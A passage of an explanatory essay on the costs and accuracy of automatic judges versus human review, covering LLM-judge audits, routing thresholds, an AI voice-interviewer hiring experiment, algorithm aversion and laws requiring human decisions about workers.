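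Those judges are now old, but the limit remains if judges and the systems they assess improve equally quickly, because it depends on their relative accuracy. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises from twofold to fourfold. Larger savings are therefore possible where judging is much easier than doing the work, or where there are enough human verdicts to train a specialised evaluator. For example, checking whether a draft quotes the right interest rate is easier than writing the draft, but deciding whether its recommendation is sound may not be.

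### Thousands of automatic verdicts

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, tested how much automatic verdicts add to a fixed number of human ones. They evaluated systems that look up documents before answering a question. For one system, they began with 200 cases labelled using datasets that people had annotated, then added up to 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They modelled the judge's errors instead of treating its verdicts as correct.

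The 95% interval for the share of correct answers narrowed from 12.5 percentage points to 11.5. The interval for the share of cases in which the system behaved appropriately narrowed from 9.4 points to 8.0. Declining to answer counted as appropriate when the system hadn't found the right documents. The average error of the estimates hardly changed.

An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of human verdicts, so the 5,000 automatic verdicts narrowed the interval about as much as 35 human verdicts would have for the first measure and 75 for the second. At $0.10 each, the automatic verdicts would cost $500, which would buy 50 human verdicts at $10 each. The company would therefore get a narrower interval by spending the $500 on human verdicts for the first measure and on automatic verdicts for the second.

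The judge was lenient, passing 88% of the system's correct answers but also 43% of its wrong ones. With those error rates and about 30% of answers correct, even unlimited automatic verdicts would be worth only about 40 human ones on the first measure. The experiment had already obtained most of that benefit, so a stricter judge would help much more than another 5,000 verdicts from this one. The study tested only one judge in this way, and current models may well be better.

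Adding different judges doesn't help much either if they make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used three sets of questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. Many people had labelled each question, often differently. The researchers measured how closely the verdicts of 32 language models matched the spread of people's answers, and compared that with how closely a few randomly drawn human labels matched it.

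Together, the 32 models did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels on the three sets. Li and colleagues estimate that a similar panel of unlimited size would reach only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. At the prices used here, 32 automatic verdicts would cost $3.20 and replace human labels worth $23 to $38, so the panel could still be good value. But a company that needed the equivalent of ten human labels per question could not get it by adding more models of the same kind.

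### Forecasting a slow judge

People can also stand in for a trusted reviewer, as an automatic evaluator does. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) describes a reviewer who scores research papers from 1 to 10 but has time for only a few. In his example, forecasters have a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, and she then reviews ten chosen at random. Her ten scores show how accurate the forecasters are and how best to combine their predictions for the other 90.

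Gooen suggests that a reviewer who has only a few papers to review could spend 40 hours on each instead of the usual four.

The forecasters need a reason to report what they really expect. If they are predicting whether the reviewer will accept a paper, the organiser can penalise each forecaster by the squared difference between her stated probability of acceptance and the result, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. A forecaster who thinks acceptance is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she says 100%.

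Random selection gives forecasters a reason to take every paper seriously, since any of them may be chosen for review. The reviewer might learn more from each review if she chose the papers with the most doubtful predictions, but Gooen notes that forecasters would then have an incentive to concentrate on the papers they expected her to choose.

The audit formula applies here too, with the forecasts as the cheap verdicts. Suppose a thorough review costs $2,000, forecasts cost $100 a paper, and the rescaled forecasts correlate with the reviewer's scores at 0.7. The cheapest way for her to estimate the average score is to review about 23% of the papers, which would cost 76% as much as getting the same precision from reviews alone. Reviewing only 10% would raise that figure to 84%. Forecasts cost much more than automatic verdicts, so they have to be fairly accurate to be worth buying.

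*Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* considers the same split for a judge who will assess a policy's effects ten years later, and leans towards spending little on the evaluators. That could be sensible when the goal is a useful prediction for each question, because the reviews then serve mainly to encourage honest forecasts. Estimating an average accurately also requires enough reviews to correct the errors that forecasters share.

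Forecasters can also help the reviewer directly by summarising a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Gooen warns that this could bias her, since forecasters would benefit if she agreed with their predictions. As a simple precaution, she can score the audit sample before seeing any forecasts or arguments. The forecasters will still learn to predict her quirks as well as her good judgement, because they are paid to predict both.

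## When is each approach used?

An audit corrects the automatic judge's average score, but the company still has to decide whether the judge is worth building and whose judgement is final on an individual draft.

Lawmakers have long faced a similar choice. They can forbid driving above 50 kilometres an hour, which is a rule, or driving too fast for the conditions, which lawyers call a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to set the limit in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because each driver has to work out what it requires, and so does a court after an accident.

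The choice between the approaches depends partly on how often the question comes up. Millions of people drive down ordinary streets every day, so it is worth considerable effort to set one speed limit for all of them. Hardly anyone has to drive past an escaped elephant, so a court can decide whether the driver's speed was reasonable if that happens.

An automatic evaluator resembles a rule, because much of its cost comes before the first case. Human judgement costs about the same every time, like a standard. (Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate matter. A rule can be complicated, with different limits for rain, fog and lorries. A simple one forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, much as the flat buyer's filter excludes a good flat of 49 square metres.)

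### How many cases pay for an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator costs $50,000 to build and, as in the audit example, a human verdict costs $10 and an automatic one $0.10. The evaluator saves $9.90 per case, so it pays for itself after about 5,050 cases.

That assumes the machine makes no more mistakes than the person. If a wrong verdict costs $200, and the person is wrong 5% of the time and the machine 7%, the machine's extra errors cost $4 a case. This reduces the saving to $5.90 a case and raises the break-even point to about 8,475 cases. If the machine is wrong more than 9.95% of the time, its extra errors cost more than the $9.90 it saves on each case, so the evaluator never recovers its cost and each additional case adds to the loss.

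The machine may also be more accurate than the human judge, as formulas often are in hiring. If it were wrong only 4% of the time, it would save another $2 per case and recover its cost after about 4,200 cases.

The $200 is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. A bank can look up what it lost on bad loans, but a consultancy has no record of what a dull report cost it. The loss is even harder to estimate when a buyer never sees a flat they would have loved.

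### When a person should see the case

Even a machine that is worth using overall will be unsure about some cases. It should pass a case to a person when its own expected loss is greater than the cost of the review plus the person's expected loss. If q is the chance that the machine is wrong, h the chance that the person is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review, the condition is

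qL > c + hL, or q > c/L + h

If an error costs $200, a review costs $10 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, human review is worthwhile when the machine's chance of error is above 10%. That threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error (5%), plus the reviewer's error rate (5%). For a yes-or-no verdict, the machine's chance of error never needs to exceed 50%, since it could give the opposite answer. So if an error costs less than about $22, no case is worth a $10 review.

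Suppose the machine has a 2% chance of error on each of 900 cases and a 30% chance on each of another 100.

| Who decides | Expected errors | Cost of errors | Cost of judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides all 1,000 | 50 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| The machine decides all 1,000 | 48 | $9,600 | $100 | $9,700 |
| The machine passes the doubtful 100 to a person | 23 | $4,600 | $1,100 | $5,700 |

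The machine is slightly more accurate than the person overall, but using both more than halves the number of errors.

This depends on how accurately the person judges the cases where the machine's verdict is uncertain. A partner who is wrong about 5% of all drafts may be wrong about 25% of these, perhaps because they are borderline. At 25%, the review saves exactly as much as it costs. If the error rate is higher, the company should leave even these cases to the machine.

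Suppose partners misjudge 5% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones. If sending out a bad report and holding back a good one each cost $200, the partners should read every draft whose chance of being bad is between 10% and 90%. If sending out a bad report costs $1,000 and holding back a good one costs $50, they should read those between about 1% and 38%. Most of these drafts look fine. The machine can reject a draft without human review if its chance of being bad is somewhat above 50%.

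The company still needs to audit a random sample of the drafts that never go to a partner under this rule, because a machine can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

Some companies now sell models designed for this kind of routing. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) discusses one called Jev. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, suggests using confidence thresholds to determine when software acts on its own and when it sends a case for review. Hill points out that such a threshold can shift the practical power to decide from people to software.

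The threshold for sending a case to a person also depends on whose losses the company counts. If a wrong verdict costs an employer $200 and the worker another $4,800, the threshold falls from 10% to 5.2% once the calculation includes both losses. An employer that counts only its own losses will send too few cases to a person.

### Three ways to divide the work

Spam filters work without human review because having somebody read every message first would defeat their purpose. A mistake usually does little harm, since the message is still in the spam folder. California's new law on automated decisions about workers covers a very wide range of scoring and classifying software but expressly excludes spam filters (National Law Review, *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026).

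Automatic evaluation can be used to draw up a shortlist from which a person then chooses. Dating sites work this way, and employers can hire in a similar way. In an experiment John Horton published in 2017, an online labour market used an algorithm to recommend workers to employers. According to Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, the recommendations improved the matches and helped to fill more vacancies. A shortlist can give an employer most of the benefit of judging everybody. She will notice any unsuitable people on it, but to find out whether it left out suitable ones, she also needs to look at a few random rejects.

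On coding benchmarks, automated tests grade every attempt and people check a sample. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed some of the changes and found the pass rates much too high. But if people check only 8% of the results, the automated grader's mistakes on the other 92% go uncorrected. That is acceptable for estimating how good a system is, but much less so for deciding who gets a job.

### An AI that holds the interview

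Jabarian and Henkel studied a different division of work, in which a machine collected the information and people made the decisions. Between March and June 2025, their partner, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions, received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two.

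The AI identified itself as an AI at the start and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer, and the applicants knew this.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
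| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.6% | 5.4% |

The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse on offers and retention.

More offers alone don't show that the interviews were better, since the recruiters may have been more lenient towards applicants they hadn't interviewed. They gave the lowest of three scores to 22% of the AI's interviews and 43% of their own, and the highest to 14% of each. But if they had simply lowered their standards, we would expect more of the people with offers to drop out. Instead, the share of offers that led to at least a month's work rose slightly, from about 53% to 56%.

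Staying in a call-centre job for a month is limited evidence that someone was a good hire. A revised version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

They think the AI's main advantage was consistency. Each recruiter asks slightly different questions, which adds noise to what the firm learns about applicants. The AI's interviews varied less, though it still adapted its questions to the answers. The measured difference in coverage was small. In the 2025 version, 42% of the AI's interviews counted as comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'.

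The Apgar score divides the work the other way round, with people judging the facts and a formula combining them. In hiring, formulas have usually combined facts better than experts have, so the firm might have gained more by automating the decision, but the experiment didn't test this.

The recruiters also relied less on the AI's interviews than on their own. When a recruiter had interviewed the candidate, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9 or 10 percentage point higher chance of an offer. When the AI had interviewed the candidate, the figure was only 4 to 7 points, depending on which other differences Jabarian and Henkel controlled for, and recruiters gave more weight to the language test. They may have been sensibly cautious about unfamiliar evidence, or they may have made too little use of what the AI's interviews revealed.

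The savings depended heavily on wages. Jabarian and Henkel assumed a set-up cost of $10,000 and used adjusted estimates of what each interview cost. With expensive recruiters and a cheap AI, at $6.37 and $1.30 an interview, the AI would pay for itself after 1,972 interviews. At the lower wages in the Philippines, where a human interview cost about $2.48, an AI at $2.06 would need 23,810 interviews, and one at $3.03 would never pay. Allowing for crashes raised all the break-even numbers. (The AI had technical problems in 7% of its interviews.)

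The researchers registered the study in advance and report that the firm had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm. The results cover one employer and one kind of job, and an AI that can interview applicants for call-centre jobs may do worse at interviewing candidates to manage a call centre.

### Distrust of algorithms

An accurate and cheap machine is of little use if people refuse to use it. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two online field studies with more than 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary for marketers, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) suggest that people assume algorithms will be worse at tasks that humans approach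 with intuition or emotion.

People's idea of which tasks are subjective can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more likely to click on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice if it said that quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. The speed-dating studies give that claim little support, since questionnaires predicted none of the attraction specific to a pair. Wording that makes a task sound objective can therefore lead people to trust an algorithm more than the evidence justifies.

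In other experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) found that people preferred algorithms across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. The two findings are compatible if people see forecasting as calculation and dating as a matter of taste. Companies seem to expect people to distrust algorithms where taste is involved. Logg and colleagues give the example of Stitch Fix, which uses both algorithms and people to choose clothes for customers and puts a personal note from a stylist in every shipment.

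But subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because music is very subjective. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that hundreds of millions of people use streaming services that recommend songs by algorithm, and millions of Americans use dating sites, while people resist algorithms in medicine. The stakes may explain some of this. People can quickly skip a bad song or ignore a bad match, but a patient may not find out about a bad diagnosis until much later.

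### The wish to be judged by a person

People may object to a machine's verdict even if they believe it is accurate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, draws on Stephen Gilliland's theory of what makes a selection procedure seem fair to applicants. They want the procedure to be consistent and relevant to the job, and they want a chance to show what they can do, an explanation and respectful treatment. A machine could easily be more consistent than a person and still leave applicants feeling that nobody had listened to them.

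The evidence from the interview experiment is mixed. Given the choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI. Those interviewed by the AI rated the conversation as less natural, but they were about as willing to recommend the firm to a friend, and fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0%). However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

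Some applicants may have chosen the AI because it was available at any hour. They all knew that a person would make the hiring decision, so the 78% were choosing only who would ask the questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many would accept a machine deciding whether they got the job.

Offering a choice also has a drawback for applicants. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores on average, so an employer who can see the choice can infer something about their scores. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes later research by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi on this problem. If employers come to see a request for one kind of interviewer as a bad sign, applicants may feel they have to choose the other.

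An employer can count some of these objections as costs of using the machine. If one applicant in twenty walks out, for example, the employer has to pay to find a replacement. But if people have a right to a human decision, as they do under some laws, no saving is large enough to override it.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. In both cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

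The law applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an obvious way to avoid it is to have a person approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

California's SB 947 addresses the same problem with two levels of reliance. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer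 can't use the output for that decision. National Law Review notes that the law doesn't define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A reviewer then finds from the file that the employee was on protected leave. The software may have counted the absences correctly, but it lacked the reason for them, much as the automatic judge in the house-extension example lacked the source passages.

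The law's ban on decisions by machine alone covers firing a worker but not rejecting an applicant. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring and promotion as well. California also passed a law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

Such laws in effect require people to review every decision of certain kinds, whatever the review costs. Their effect on accuracy depends on how carefully people review. Suppose software recommends dismissing 100 workers and is wrong about ten of them. A reviewer who reads the files and catches nine of the mistakes prevents nine wrongful dismissals, while one who glances at the score and agrees prevents none. In the second case, the workers may also find it harder to complain because a person has approved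 the decision. This is presumably why California requires corroborating evidence and not just a signature.

People can also rely on a machine too little. Jabarian and Henkel cite research finding that judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations and that people gave too little weight to AI predictions in radiology and fact-checking. If the machine is usually right, a reviewer who often disagrees with it will add errors as well as remove them. There may be other reasons to require human review, such as giving the worker a person to argue with, but it doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate.

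### What cheaper machines do to human work

A further fall in the price of each automatic verdict would hardly change the break-even point. If verdicts cost one cent instead of ten, the $50,000 evaluator would pay for itself after 5,005 cases instead of 5,050. The set-up cost matters far more. A company can write instructions for a language-model judge in an afternoon. If a fairly rough check against 50 human verdicts at $10 each is enough, the set-up costs little more than $500 and pays for itself after about 50 cases. Automatic evaluation then becomes worthwhile for questions that come up too rarely to justify a specially built evaluator.

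A language-model judge also blurs Kaplow's distinction. A company can tell it to pass reports that are "good enough to send", which is a standard, and apply that standard for a few cents per report. But Kaplow's rules also let people find out easily what is allowed before they act. A driver can read a speed limit off a sign, whereas an analyst can't tell from "good enough to send" what the judge will accept. She could run her drafts through the judge until one passes, but that again risks overoptimisation.

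The threshold for human review, c/L + h, doesn't depend on the price of the machine, so cheaper verdicts don't make a doubtful case any less worth a partner's time. They can, however, change how many doubtful cases there are. Hill imagines a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions and can now afford to check all of them by machine. If it has 100,000 transactions, people used to check 10,000. If the machine flags 3% for a person, they now check 3,000. If it flags 15%, they check 15,000, which is more than before.

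Hill suggests that human effort may move to such exceptions, to choosing the criteria, and to deciding whether the evidence is good enough to act on. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has established as a general result. Routine human checking might equally just disappear.

The interview experiment provides some direct evidence, though from only one firm. Among people who applied online and eventually started work, the AI reduced the median wait for an interview from 0.51 to 0.32 days. But the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days, perhaps because the recruiters had to review a conversation they hadn't taken part in. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. These figures measure waiting, not hours of work, so the recruiters may still have spent less time on each applicant.
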